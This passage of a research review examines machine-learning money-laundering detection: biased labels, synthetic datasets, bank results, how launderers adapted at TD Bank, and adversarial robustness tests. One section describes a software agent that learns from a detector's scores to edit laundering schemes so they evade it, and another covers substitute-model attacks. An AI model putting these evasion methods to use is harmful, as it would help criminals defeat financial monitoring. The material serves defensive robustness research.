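| Customers with this behaviour | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Launderers among them | 500 | 500 |
| Launderers the rules flagged | 400 | 10 |
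| Launderers the analysts reported | 360 | 9 |
| True share of launderers | 10% | 10% |
| Share the model learns | 7.2% | 0.18% |

The two groups are equally risky, but the new model scores the cash group 40 times higher. If the bank sets its alert threshold at 5%, the model flags everyone in the cash group and nobody in the other. It catches 500 of the 1,000 launderers, a recall of 50%. But the bank knows about only 369 launderers, and the model flags 360 of them, so the bank measures a recall of 98%.

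The next round of training makes this worse. Analysts now review only the cash group, so even the nine reports about transfers disappear, unless a tip from staff or the police leads to new ones. The model's features can add to the effect. Jullum and colleagues' model uses the outcomes of earlier alerts, so a customer whom nobody has reviewed starts with a clean record.

Some researchers treat unreviewed customers as innocent, reasonably arguing that almost all of them are. If 0.1% of DNB's ordinary transactions involved laundering, only about 14 of the 13,782 in the training data would be wrongly labelled. But correcting those labels would not solve the main problem, which is that the reported cases include hardly any of the laundering that the old system missed.

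A bank could instead train its model only on customers who triggered alerts, so that it never labels unreviewed customers as innocent. Jensen and Iosifidis set out two conditions under which such a model can also be used to find new cases. First, among customers with the same features, those the old system flagged must be no more likely to deserve a report than those it did not flag. Second, every kind of customer who deserves a report must have had some chance of triggering an alert, which is not true if the old system had a blind spot.

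Researchers can measure the gap in simulations because they know who the launderers are. In *KONTOGRAPH* (2026), which simulates payments and the reviews that follow, only 14.5% of criminal payments receive a confirmed label, and evasive versions of a scheme receive one about half as often as standard versions. *KONTOGRAPH* warns that its ranking of models reflects these biased labels. A model that finds more evasive laundering could rank lower because many of its correct alerts would count as mistakes.

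Even the reported cases may not be laundering. *Beyond Defensive Reporting* (2026), a study of insurance claims, labelled a claim as laundering if the insurer had denied it and filed a report. According to public court records, none of these cases had led to a prosecution for money laundering. The model ranked laundering claims better when its positive examples also included every other claim that investigators had looked into, such as those involving suspected fraud. This may be because the crimes resemble each other, or because the same team investigates both and finds the same things suspicious.

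Some labels come from outside this loop. OCBC's positive cases include customers whose funds the police had seized, and fraud victims can lead the police to a mule whom the bank's rules missed. However, most of the customers labelled innocent in the model's training data were never reviewed.

### What synthetic data can show

Researchers use artificial transactions when they lack access to bank records or want to know for certain which accounts are laundering money. AMLSim, an early simulator from IBM, generates ordinary payments and then inserts laundering patterns such as fan-in (many accounts paying one) and cycles. Östman and colleagues criticise it for covering mainly the layering stage and for not letting money enter or leave the simulated system. A later IBM project, AMLWorld, simulates people and companies through all three stages of laundering. Its creators released six datasets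 but not the simulator, and Östman and colleagues say it is unclear how the creators chose its settings.

SAML-D is a separate dataset of about 9.5 million transactions. It includes 17 types of laundering, which together make up about 0.1% of the transactions. Nahimana and Gaba (2026), in *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money*, trained models on its earlier transactions and tested them on the latest ones, as a bank would have to. Boosted trees scored 0.047 on PR-AUC, which summarises precision over all levels of recall. A perfect model scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0.001, the share of laundering in the data, so the model was far better than chance but still weak. At a strict threshold it raised 72 alerts, of which 64 were correct. If laundering was as common in the test period as in the whole dataset, there were roughly 1,400 cases, and the model caught under 5%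 of them. Adding anomaly detectors reduced the alerts to 65 but lost five of the correct ones.

Östman and colleagues built a simulator, AMLGENTEX, that spreads accounts over several banks and can remove or falsify labels. Their test dataset has 100,000 accounts at 12 banks, and 1,850 of the accounts are used to launder money, in schemes that span up to seven banks. All the models did worse as the researchers removed labels. Two graph networks performed best overall and gained the most from extra labels, which suggests that a bank with few confirmed cases may benefit less from using these networks.

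However, the researchers partly chose how difficult this dataset is, by adjusting the launderers' behaviour until about 98% of a simple decision tree's alerts were false. They did this to match figures that consultancies had published for real banks, but the evidence for 98% is weak, so a model's precision on this data can't be used to estimate its precision at a bank.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *TransXion* that most synthetic datasets insert laundering from a fixed set of templates. A model can score well by learning the templates, so a high score is weak evidence that it would detect other schemes. Their dataset has about 3 million transactions among 50,000 people and businesses. It varies the laundering schemes and gives each person or business a profile, so that a payment can be suspicious because it is out of character. Detection models performed substantially worse on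 it than on AMLSim, AMLWorld and SAML-D. This supports the objection, although the dataset could be harder without being more realistic.

Synthetic data let researchers compare models under controlled conditions, test how much damage missing labels do, and measure true recall, which no bank can measure. But the scores depend on what the designer believes laundering looks like. *KONTOGRAPH* makes this point about its own results, because the same author designed both the simulated criminals and the detector. Nahimana and Gaba likewise say that results on synthetic data, including their own, are not estimates of performance in use.

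### Results from real banks

HSBC developed a detection system with Google and piloted it in 2021. *Fighting money launderers with artificial intelligence at HSBC*, an article on Google's website by HSBC's Richard May (2023), reported that the system identified two to four times as much suspicious activity as the old rules, with 60% fewer alerts. HSBC compared the 12 months after the system went live with the 12 months before, adjusting for the time of year and leaving out the first month, when a backlog might have distorted the results.

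Google sells the system and uses HSBC's figures to advertise it on its product page, Google Cloud's *Anti Money Laundering AI*. May refers to 60% fewer alerts, while HSBC's *Harnessing the power of AI to fight financial crime* refers to 60% fewer false-positive cases. More recently, the bank's head of financial crime risk models told a conference that the system finds more than twice as many SARs as the old one (O'Donogue, 2025, *How Google AI tech helped HSBC revolutionize its AML system*).

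If HSBC's figures are right, each alert is now five times as likely to lead to a finding, since the new system produces twice as many findings from 40% as many alerts. This also implies that the old rules missed at least half of the suspicious activity that the new system finds, assuming that customers' behaviour and analysts' standards stayed about the same. But a before-and-after comparison can't rule out changes in either. HSBC counted what its investigators found suspicious, and gave no estimate of how much laundering the new system misses.

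OCBC's results come from the bank's own staff and cover one month of live use. Analysts confirmed money mules in 89% of the model's alerts, compared with 61% under the old rules. Monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302, so the number of confirmed mules rose from about 129 to about 269. Even the old rules' 61% is far above the share of justified alerts in ordinary transaction monitoring, probably because the bank was looking for one specific kind of customer and had police orders to learn from. The 89% is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would find laundering in general.

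In tests on data from December 2025, OCBC's model had a recall of 82%, measured only on cases that analysts had reviewed. The model scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week and analysts can investigate about 100, so for more than 99% of cases nobody knows whether the model was right.

Other studies measured how well a model sorts existing alerts. In their vendor-linked study, Eddin and colleagues found that a model could remove 80% of false alerts while keeping over 90% of justified ones. If 3,000 of every 100,000 alerts were justified, this would leave about 19,400 false alerts and at least 2,700 justified ones, raising the justified share from 3% to about 12%. The bank would lose up to 300 reports, and the model couldn't make up for them by finding launderers the rules missed, because it only sorts alerts the rules have already raised.

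Jullum and colleagues' model needed to flag fewer transactions than DNB's existing system to catch the same share of the reported ones. But every reported transaction in their data had first triggered an alert from the existing system, so the test could not show that the model caught more laundering.

Later work on DNB's graph network suggests how hard the task is when the data include millions of ordinary customers. A chart in *Bruk av grafbasert maskinlæring til deteksjon av hvitvasking* (Johannessen, 2026), a presentation of the results, compares graph networks with boosted trees and an ordinary neural network. Its scale runs only from about 0.08 to 0.20 for PR-AUC, but from 0.84 to 0.92 for ROC-AUC. ROC-AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random reported customer above a random unreported one, so it can be high even when most alerts are false. A vendor or bank that quotes only ROC-AUC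 can make a model look much better than it does to the analysts who review its alerts.

None of these banks measured undetected laundering. Sampling unflagged customers, as the Dutch Banking Association recommends, would be expensive. The illustrative bank with a million customers and a recall of 70% misses 300 launderers among 979,320 unflagged customers. If its analysts investigated 1,000 of these customers at random and recognised every launderer, they would find 0.3 on average. Finding ten would take about 33,000 investigations, more than the 20,680 alerts that the system already produces. The bank could find more by concentrating on customers just below the alert threshold, but its model already scores them as somewhat suspicious, so this would reveal little about launderers with low scores.

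## What is known about how launderers adapt

To avoid detection, launderers can change the amounts they move, the route the money takes, the names on the accounts, or the bank. They can also leave banks for another sector, such as property, or pay bank staff to help them. Changes in amounts are the easiest to study because they leave a pattern in one bank's records. When launderers move to another bank or sector, usually nobody holds records of both the old and new methods, so researchers rely on court cases and indirect statistics.

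### Keeping amounts below a threshold

The best-known adaptation is structuring, which criminals began after the Bank Secrecy Act required American banks to report large cash transactions. They split their deposits to stay below the public $10,000 threshold, and in 1986 Congress made this a crime. *Searching for Smurfs* (Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer, 2025) points out that many banks' own systems still use simple thresholds like this one, protected mainly by secrecy. But bank employees have sometimes helped criminals, so these thresholds may not stay secret.

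The study tests whether launderers knew the thresholds at Spar Nord, the Danish bank where Jensen works. Someone laundering a large sum can move it in large transactions, which are more likely to trigger an alert, or in many small ones, which take more time and more helpers. A launderer who knew the threshold could keep each transaction just below it, limiting both the risk of an alert and the number of transactions. If enough launderers did this, the bank's records would show too many transactions just below the threshold and too few just above it.

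To judge what is too many, the researchers need to know what the records would look like without structuring. They sort transactions into bands by size and fit a smooth curve to the bands further from the threshold, where they expect no structuring. They then extend the curve across the threshold and compare it with the actual figures:

ζ = Σ(below) (nᵢ − n̂ᵢ) + Σ(above) (n̂ᵢ − nᵢ)

Here nᵢ is the actual share of transactions in band i, and n̂ᵢ is the share the curve predicts. The first sum measures the excess just below the threshold and the second measures the shortfall just above it, so a positive ζ suggests structuring. To allow for chance, the researchers recalculate ζ on 10,000 random resamples of the data. They count the result as evidence only if about 95% of the values are above zero.

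They first tried this on artificial data resembling two types of transaction at the bank, one with about 50,000 transactions a year and one with about 250,000. They keep the types secret to avoid helping launderers. They removed some transactions above the threshold and replaced each with smaller ones below it. When they did this to 0.5% of all transactions, all three versions of the test detected it in both datasets. At 0.1%, all three missed it in the smaller dataset, and two of the three detected it in the larger one.

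None of the versions found structuring in Spar Nord's real transactions from 2019. The table gives ζ for the version that uses two bands above the threshold.

| | About 50,000 transactions | About 250,000 transactions |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, no structuring | −0.46% | −0.02% |
| Simulated, 0.1% structured | −0.15% | 0.30% |
| Simulated, 0.5% structured | 1.05% | 1.50% |
| Real transactions | −3.22% | −0.27% |

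The result for the smaller dataset is weaker than the simulations suggest. Its ζ of −3.22% is far below zero, probably because ordinary customers' payments don't follow the fitted curve closely. In the simulation, structuring 0.5% of transactions raised ζ by about 1.5 percentage points. The same rise in the real data would have left ζ at about −1.7%, and this version of the test would have missed the structuring. The larger dataset is close enough to the curve that the test would probably have detected structuring on that scale.

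The bank switched off the threshold for the smaller set of transactions sometime in 2020 or 2021, which allowed Jensen and colleagues to run another check. If launderers had been keeping below the threshold, they would no longer have had a reason to. The researchers compared the month before the change with the same period a year later, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions. They found no significant difference (p = 0.26), and found none when they used two months of data. They did find differences over longer periods, which they attribute to the Covid-19 lockdown.

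This check can detect only large changes. At the 2019 rate, a month contains about 4,200 transactions, and with samples of that size the gap must reach about 3 percentage points to be significant. Structuring 0.5% of transactions would create a gap of less than 1 point. The check also assumes launderers would have found out that the threshold was gone.

The study is therefore good evidence against widespread structuring around one threshold at one bank in 2019, and weaker evidence about the other threshold. It can't rule out a leak to a few people, because in the smaller simulated dataset the test missed 49 large transactions that the researchers had split into 106 smaller ones, and a single laundering group could do that much. The test also wouldn't detect launderers who knew the threshold but stayed well below it, or who had found a bank where they didn't need to worry about thresholds.

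### How launderers used TD Bank

Some American launderers found such a bank in TD Bank, the tenth-largest in the United States, which pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiring to launder money and to violate the Bank Secrecy Act. The bank and its parent company agreed to pay over $1.8 billion, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024), and FinCEN imposed a record penalty of $1.3 billion. The fullest account is the Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts*, which the bank accepted as accurate. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) adds details that the bank neither admitted nor denied.

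Three laundering networks moved about $670 million through TD Bank. The largest belonged to Da Ying Sze, who tried many financial institutions and told investigators that TD Bank had by far the most permissive policies. He moved most of his money through it, about $474 million between January 2018 and February 2021. Another network collected money in the United States and withdrew it from cash machines in Colombia. TD Bank charged this network lower fees than other banks did, and some of its branches issued cards without seeing the people named on them.

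Other banks' controls seem to have helped push launderers towards TD Bank. In September 2019, TD Bank's compliance managers acknowledged that competitors had introduced safeguards against the Colombian scheme and that the people shut out by those banks were now trying to use TD Bank. Withdrawals in Colombia from TD Bank accounts rose from $28.6 million in 2018 to $151.8 million in 2021. FinCEN also describes a group of supposed precious-metals companies that started using TD Bank at about the time another bank closed their accounts, which had been open for less than a month. This evidence shows launderers comparing banks and choosing a weak one, though not how much of the money came from other banks.

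Sze made little effort to hide the size of his deposits. He sometimes deposited more than $1 million in cash in a day, far above the $10,000 reporting threshold, and the bank filed cash reports. But 564 of these reports, covering about $413 million, did not name him as the person making the transaction. Staff usually named only the account holders, who were fronts for Sze. He therefore got much of the benefit of avoiding the reports without splitting up his deposits. The test used at Spar Nord would not have caught him, because it detects amounts just below a threshold.

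TD Bank's monitoring software was little obstacle to launderers. Between January 2018 and April 2024, it did not check 92% of transactions, worth $18.3 trillion. It left out domestic electronic transfers between banks, most cheques and transfers between the bank's own accounts. In 2011 the bank had also switched off several rules for large cash deposits by businesses, supposedly to recalibrate them, and it left them off until late 2022. According to the Department of Justice, one of these rules would have raised about 161 alerts on the main account of a network posing as jewellery traders, and 271 on accounts that Sze controlled.

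Some rules were active but almost useless. TD Bank applied two rules designed for wire transfers to Zelle, a service for sending money between individuals. The rules raised an alert when a customer received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days. But Zelle customers at the bank could move no more than $10,000 in 30 days, so hardly anyone could trigger an alert, and launderers could stay below the thresholds without knowing them.

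### What bribed staff did

Bank staff were harder to avoid than the software, because they saw who was bringing in the cash. Several reported Sze's network internally, and one described "possible laundering money". The compliance department was understaffed and told branches they did not need to keep reporting customers it already knew about. Some employees took this to mean the bank had accepted the activity.

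Sze gave others gift cards worth more than $57,000 in total, about $12 for every $100,000 he moved through the bank, so that they would keep processing his transactions. The IRS's *TD Bank insider pleads guilty to facilitating $2m in money laundering* describes an employee who accepted over $11,000 of these cards and left Sze's name off the cash reports, even after a colleague warned him that the activity looked like laundering.

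Five bank employees helped launderers move money to Colombia, often in return for bribes of $50 to $2,500 per account. They opened accounts for shell companies and people who weren't present, replaced blocked cards, and opened new accounts when the bank closed old ones. Launderers moved about $39 million through the accounts these employees opened, in almost 195,000 cash withdrawals averaging $200 each. The bank did not identify the employees' role until police arrested one of them in October 2023.

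An employee who helps launderers is a problem for even a good detection model. If the model raises an alert on an account, the employee can open another under a new name so the launderer can start again. The employee also supplies some of the information the model relies on, such as the customer's identity and line of business.

TD Bank was an extreme case. FinCEN found that it knowingly spent about a tenth as much as similar banks on preventing laundering, and its own staff called it an "easy target". The case therefore shows little about how launderers behave at a bank with working controls, beyond the fact that some of them leave. Launderers were attracted by features such as the fees, the branches that accepted piles of cash and the accounts that stayed open. They could discover these by using the bank, as any customer could, without anyone leaking a threshold or explaining an alert.

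### Where laundering goes when a route closes

If launderers can move to an easier bank, they can also move to another country or method. Colella, Maskus and Peri (2024), in *Unintended Consequences of Money-Laundering Regulations*, studied what happened in the United States after Caribbean financial centres tightened their rules in 2009. They used leaked records, including the Panama Papers, to count each American county's links to these centres before the change, then compared counties with many links to those with few.

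*When Offshore Money Comes Home*, a summary of a later version of the study by the research institute RFBerlin, reports that counties with links to the Caribbean lost 3% of their offshore connections and gained about 0.6% more businesses. Nationwide, that is roughly 47,000 extra businesses, worth about $14 billion. The extra businesses tended to have few employees and unusually high revenue per employee, as one would expect of front companies set up to disguise criminal money as sales. The effect was strongest in areas with heavy drug trafficking, and cash purchases of property also became more common in the affected counties.

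The researchers call this evidence indirect because they could not identify any particular business as a front. The change also came during a deep recession, and the affected counties, mostly on the coasts and in financial centres, may have recovered differently from the rest of the country. The small workforces and the link to drug trafficking make laundering a more likely explanation. Listed companies' investment also showed no similar effect, which ordinary tax avoidance might have produced. But the figure of 47,000 is only a rough estimate.

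Even if all the laundering moved elsewhere, the Caribbean rules may have made crime slightly less profitable. Suppose cleaning a dollar costs a launderer 25 cents offshore and 30 cents through a front company, and new rules raise the offshore cost to 40 cents. The launderer switches to the front company and pays 5 cents more per dollar than before. With no alternative to laundering offshore, the increase would have been 15 cents.

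Evidence from Colombia suggests that launderers respond more to enforcement than to rules. *Drug Money and Bank Lending* examined bank deposits after the country introduced stricter controls. Deposits grew more slowly in areas with more drug activity, but the difference became noticeable only after 18 months, when prosecutors were receiving far more laundering cases. Launderers may have waited to see whether the authorities were serious, or they may have needed that long to find another method. The slower growth doesn't show where the money went instead.

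Displacement makes a bank's own results hard to interpret. If a bank files fewer suspicious activity reports a year after adopting a new model, launderers may have stopped, moved to another bank or learned to avoid the model. The bank can't easily tell which happened, and it benefits in the same way whether they stopped or moved. But a launderer who moves to a bank with weak monitoring, as TD's was, may be harder for the authorities to catch than before.

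### Whether launderers try to outwit the software

Researchers disagree about how carefully launderers plan, and some describe them as calculating opponents. *Simulating and Classifying Behavior in Adversarial Environments Based on Action-State Traces* (Borrajo, Veloso and Shah, 2020), a study from the bank JPMorgan, argues that launderers can invent entirely new methods faster than banks respond. An investigator has to notice the method and recommend a new control, and the bank then has to adjust its models. By that time the money may be long gone. The study makes this argument when describing the problem and tests its own detection method on simulated customers, so it provides no evidence of how often real launderers invent new methods.

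Others doubt that launderers need such sophisticated methods. The University of Maryland's *Banks' Efforts to Curb Money Laundering Fail Abysmally, Says UMD Criminologist* reports that a study co-led by the criminologist Peter Reuter found that banks largely fail to stop laundering. The article says that drug dealers with bags of cash have become less common as electronic methods have spread, yet in 2020 Sze was still handing bank tellers hundreds of thousands of dollars at a time. The Colombian network reused the same passports across its accounts and sometimes presented only photocopies.

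Court cases can make launderers look less capable than they are, because careless ones are more likely to get caught. But TD Bank didn't catch these networks on its own, and they operated for years. Sze's behaviour also fits both views. He was careless about the size of his deposits, but he put effort into what made a difference, comparing banks and paying staff to cooperate.

A simple calculation shows why this can make sense. Let p₀ be the chance of getting caught with the present method, p₁ the chance after adapting, L the loss from getting caught and k the cost of adapting. Leaving aside attitudes to risk, adapting is worthwhile if

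(p₀ − p₁) × L > k

Suppose a launderer would lose the equivalent of $200,000 if caught, and a way of evading the bank's software costs $10,000. If the chance of getting caught is 1%, even perfect evasion is worth only $2,000, so the launderer has no reason to spend the $10,000. If a better model raises the chance to 20%, evasion is worth up to $40,000 and can be worth the expense. Cheaper adaptations, such as trying another bank or handing out gift cards, can be worthwhile even when detection is weak.

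AI could lower k, for instance by making false documents or plausible transaction histories cheaper to produce. In the example, cutting the cost of evasion from $10,000 to $1,000 would make it worthwhile even at a 1% chance of getting caught. There is much less evidence on whether launderers use AI this way. Östman and colleagues write that criminals adopt new technologies rapidly and often outpace law enforcement, but they offer no data on launderers' use of AI. The networks at TD Bank succeeded with gift cards and photocopied passports, so they had little need for AI.

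The calculation also means that a bank can't infer how launderers will respond to a better model from how they respond to its present one. Launderers may use crude methods only because those methods still work. The launderers in past transactions had little reason to avoid a model that was not yet in use, so a model tested on those transactions could have lower recall once it starts catching launderers. Researchers can examine this risk before a bank uses a model by altering the transactions and measuring how many the model then misses.

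## Tests of the models against launderers who adapt

A robustness test alters the laundering in a model's test data, as a launderer trying to avoid detection might, and measures how much worse the model performs. The result depends heavily on what the researchers assume the launderer knows and can change. One type of graph network lost less than 5% of its PR-AUC under one set of assumptions and up to 70% under another.

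### What a test has to specify

Researchers first have to decide what the launderer knows. In a white-box test, the attacker knows everything about the model, including the parameters it learned in training. In a black-box test, the attacker can only submit cases and see the results. Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025), in *FRAUD-RLA*, propose a more realistic middle position for credit card fraud. They assume that fraudsters may know how detection systems generally work, but don't know the trained model's exact parameters or the past transactions of the card and the shop, which the system uses to calculate many of its features.

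Card fraudsters know at once when an attempt fails, because the payment is declined. Launderers get much less feedback, because banks don't tell customers about alerts. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026), a theoretical study, assumes that launderers learn from account freezes and estimate the threshold from the lowest score among the frozen accounts. A real launderer would notice the freeze but wouldn't see the score.

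The test must also specify what the launderer can change and how much money or effort each change takes. Launderers choose the amounts, timing and recipients of their payments, but they can't edit the bank's record of earlier alerts. Many tests only limit the size or number of changes. Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, describe their limit as a stress test, not a model of the money or effort an attack takes. That difference matters because attackers can pick the easiest method that works. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) found that successful evasion relied on a few easy changes, and that making changes harder helped only when it blocked those few. Similarly, a bank gains little from making its model harder to fool if launderers can still bribe a cashier with gift cards.

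Finally, the altered payments must be possible and must still launder money. *The Shape of Deceit* (2025) uses the term "pattern fragility" for how easily small changes stop a scheme from laundering money. If a scheme is meant to return money to its owner and the altered version sends it to a stranger, the launderer has lost the money. A test that counts this as a successful evasion overstates the threat.

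### Adversarial training

The main defence is adversarial training, in which the model learns from examples that someone has altered to fool it. Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis*, write the aim as

min over θ of [ max over G̃ in B(G, Δ) of L(f_θ(G̃), y) ]

Here G is the real network of payments, and B(G, Δ) contains every network that the launderer could produce by changing at most Δ payments. f_θ is the model with learned parameters θ, y is the set of correct answers, and L measures the model's error. The inner maximization finds the altered network G̃ on which the model's error is largest, and the outer minimization chooses θ to make this worst-case error as small as possible.

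Suppose one model makes 10 errors on the original payments and 50 in the worst case, while another makes 12 and 20. Ordinary training would favour the first model and adversarial training the second. There are too many possible payment networks to check them all, so at each training step the software searches for one that causes many errors and adjusts the model to handle it.

The model learns to resist only the changes in B(G, Δ). If the researchers leave out changes to amounts, launderers may still evade the model easily by changing amounts. If they include changes that no launderer could make, guarding against those changes may make the model less accurate on ordinary cases.

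### Rerouted payments and graph networks

Heijmans and colleagues at Delft University of Technology first tested a graph network on artificial networks, each with 8,192 accounts and about 49,000 payments. The model had to recognise 11 patterns, such as cycles and scatter-gather schemes. The attacker knew everything about the model and could send any payment to a different recipient. Rerouting 10% of payments reduced the average PR-AUC from 99% to 80%. After adversarial training, it fell only to about 88%, and it stayed near 99% on unaltered payments. Training against an attacker who rerouted 0.5% of payments gave most of this benefit.

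The drop in PR-AUC varied widely between patterns. For cycles of five or six accounts, PR-AUC fell from nearly perfect to below 60%, while scatter-gather schemes remained much easier to detect. Two of the 11 patterns depend on the payments leaving an account, which the attack hardly affects because it never changes the sender. Including these two patterns makes the average drop smaller.

Counting short cycles of payments across the network would, on its own, give a bank little protection against this kind of tampering. When the attacker had to keep those counts almost unchanged, PR-AUC under attack rose by less than one percentage point. A bank could monitor other statistics too.

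The second test used IBM's simulated AMLWorld data and a more realistic attacker. This attacker still knew everything about the model, but could reroute only illicit payments, and only to accounts already involved in laundering. The senders, amounts and dates stayed the same. The third test removed these limits and let the attacker send anyone's payments to any account.

| | Payments rerouted | PR-AUC without the defence | With adversarial training |
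|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial patterns | 10% of all payments | Fell from 99% to 80% | About 88% under attack |
| AMLWorld, illicit payments only | Up to 5% of illicit payments | Lost under 5% of its value | Little loss |
| AMLWorld, illicit payments only | 50% of illicit payments | Lost up to a fifth of its value | Lost about as much as random rerouting cost the undefended model |
| AMLWorld, any payment | 10% of all payments | Lost 39 to 70% of its value | Smaller loss, but worse on unaltered payments |

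The losses of 39 to 70% are weak evidence about real launderers. In the test period of one AMLWorld dataset, 10% of all payments is about 86,000, nearly all of them between innocent customers, while half of the illicit payments is only about 800. Randomly rerouting 10% of all payments also reduced PR-AUC by 19 to 64%, so much of the damage required no skill. Under the realistic limits, random rerouting did much less harm than the planned attack, so the choice of payments and recipients mattered.

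The choice of attacker used in training also affects how well the model detects laundering when payments are unaltered. Training against the realistic attacker changed PR-AUC on unaltered payments by at most 1.3 percentage points, and sometimes improved it. Training against the unlimited attacker reduced it by 2.0 to 6.5 points. On two of the four datasets, the model trained against the unlimited attacker did worse than the undefended one unless the attacker rerouted more than 2% of all payments. A bank that trains its model against an attacker with impossible powers could therefore miss more ordinary laundering.

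These results don't apply to every graph network. When the researchers ran the realistic attack on a second type of graph network, rerouting half of the illicit payments reduced PR-AUC by about 3% on one dataset and 24% on another. They trained the main model only once on each AMLWorld dataset, so the results don't show how much robustness would vary if a bank retrained the same model.

### Laundering cases edited to avoid a monitor

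In their work on TransXion, Chen and colleagues used a software agent as the attacker and let it change more than the recipients. The agent edited the laundering schemes in AMLWorld, including the accounts, amounts and timing. A detection model scored the edited schemes, and the agent learned from the scores which edits made laundering harder to detect. The underlying payment network stayed the same, so the results are easier to attribute to the edits.

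The edits reduced a graph network's average precision, a measure very similar to PR-AUC, from 0.638 to 0.512. They reduced the average precision of XGBoost, a version of boosted trees, from 0.376 to 0.328. XGBoost's score fell by a smaller proportion but was still much lower than the graph network's after the edits.

Training the language model on feedback from the detection model made a large difference. Without it, the language model's edits to the schemes lowered the graph network's score only to 0.538 and raised XGBoost's to 0.401. This suggests that launderers who can't see how a model responds may sometimes make themselves easier to catch.

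But launderers may not need access to the bank's own model. In another run, the researchers used a boosted-tree model to guide the edits and tested the results on the graph network. The network's average precision fell to 0.430, lower than in the earlier run. A launderer could therefore practise on a substitute model of a different kind. Building a useful substitute would still require suitable data. Both models in Chen and colleagues' experiment used the same simulated payments, but Lunghi and colleagues note that labelled fraud data are hard for attackers to get.

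### How tree models hold up

Many banks use boosted trees, but apart from Chen and colleagues' experiment, most recent evidence on how well tree models resist evasion comes from card fraud, lending and computer security.

Zeng and colleagues tested whether limiting attackers to feasible changes reduces the threat. They counted valid evasions, which are altered records that change the model's decision without breaking the researchers' rules for a valid record. Against a neural network on IEEE-CIS, a dataset of online payments, attackers achieved an average of 93.7 valid evasions when they could change any field, and 4.3 when they could change only the fields a fraudster might control. Against a neural network on loans from the American company Lending Club, they achieved 2,832.3 even with such limits.

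According to the researchers, the limits help only if the model relies on information the attacker can't change. The loan model depended heavily on fields that borrowers could influence, while the payment model relied more on the platform's internal data. A laundering model probably falls in between. Launderers control the amounts and timing of their payments but have less control over whether the bank has already reported the people they deal with, a feature OCBC uses.

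Some researchers generate attacks without any limits and then discard the impossible ones, a common shortcut that can make a model look much safer than it is. On the Lending Club data, this left only 3.7 valid evasions because the attack had wasted attempts on impossible records. An attack restricted to possible records from the start found hundreds of times as many. On the same data, adversarial training raised the neural network's PR-AUC under attack from 0.105 to 0.316, slightly above the 0.308 it scored without an attack or a defence.

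XGBoost did not consistently resist evasion better than the neural network. Under one black-box attack without limits, its PR-AUC was higher than the neural network's on the loans (0.179 compared with 0.121) but lower on the online payments (0.037 compared with 0.109). Zeng and colleagues did not test XGBoost against an attacker who kept to feasible changes from the start, so their results don't show how much such limits would protect it.

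Lunghi and colleagues tested a random forest and a neural network against an attacker that learned by trial and error. On simulated card payments, both models caught a little over 80% of ordinary fraud. When the attacker controlled every feature, 75% of its first 4,000 attempts got past the forest. When it could neither see nor change the features based on the card's and the shop's history, 28% did. Under the same restriction, 97% of attempts got past the neural network. On real European card data, 69% of attempts got past the forest even when the attacker couldn't change half of the features and didn't know another quarter.

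Tree models can also seem robust because the test doesn't suit them. Their scores change in jumps, so an attack that looks for small improvements in the score may find none. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) tested XGBoost on network traffic data and reported a robustness index between 0.852 and 0.964 under an attack of this kind, but 0.299 under a different attack.

Tree models have the advantage that software can sometimes prove that no input change below a given size would alter a decision. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos, 2025) found that the time needed for such proofs rose steeply with the number and depth of the trees. On the larger datasets, including IEEE-CIS, smaller changes were enough to alter the decisions of deeper trees. The study used at most 10,000 records per dataset, and some training methods exceeded its 48-hour limit.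 It is therefore unclear whether such proofs would be practical for a bank's model that scores millions of customers.

Even a proof of this kind covers only small changes to known behaviour. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) had planned to use altered versions of known computer attacks as a substitute for new ones, but found that the substitute didn't work. At a false-positive rate of about 1%, a random forest and XGBoost each caught over 99% of the altered attacks. When Zaro removed a whole family of attacks from the training data and tested the models on that family, the random forest caught 76% on average and XGBoost 40%. Computer attacks are only an analogy for laundering, but a model that still catches a launderer who makes slightly smaller cash deposits may similarly miss one who switches to chains of transfers.

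### Why the bank might not notice

A bank could lose much of its recall while its alerts change little. The illustrative bank used earlier has a million customers, 1,000 launderers and a false-positive rate of 2%. In this example, launderers adapt until recall falls from 70% to 35%. This drop is hypothetical, because the tests measure a loss of PR-AUC, which doesn't translate directly into a loss of recall at a bank's chosen threshold. As before, analysts wrongly close 20% of the alerts on launderers and wrongly report 2% of the innocent customers they review.

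| | Before launderers adapt | After |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts on launderers | 700 | 350 |
| Alerts on innocent customers | 19,980 | 19,980 |
| Total alerts | 20,680 | 20,330 |
| Precision | 3.4% | 1.7% |
| SARs filed | 960 | 680 |
| Unfounded-alert share | 95.4% | 96.7% |

The system now misses 650 launderers instead of 300, but total alerts fall by only 1.7%. If the false-positive rate also rose from 2% to 2.035%, the total wouldn't fall at all. The share of alerts that are unfounded rises by 1.3 percentage points, but a change in customers' habits or analysts' standards could easily cause a rise that size. Precision halves, but the bank can't calculate it because it doesn't know which alerts are correct.

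The clearest signal is a 29% fall in the number of SARs. If the figures in the table cover a year, the bank files 80 reports a month at first and about 57 at the end. If this decline takes two years, the monthly count falls by about one each month, while chance alone would typically move it up or down by about nine. Comparing whole years would reveal the decline but not its cause, and defensive reports on innocent customers could offset the decline.

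Checking a random sample of customers who didn't trigger an alert would hardly help, because 1,000 of them would include only 0.7 launderers on average, up from 0.3. Measuring recall against known cases wouldn't help either, because those cases exclude the launderers the bank missed.

### How far the tests apply to real banks

White-box tests exaggerate the threat in some respects. Heijmans and colleagues' attacker knows the model, the whole payment network and which payments are illicit. It can also reroute money through any of the criminal accounts (6,357 in one AMLWorld dataset). This treats all launderers as one organisation whose members trust each other with their money. Real launderers would have to build such a network and pay for it. They would also get little feedback, and a method that worked could stop working when the bank updated its model.

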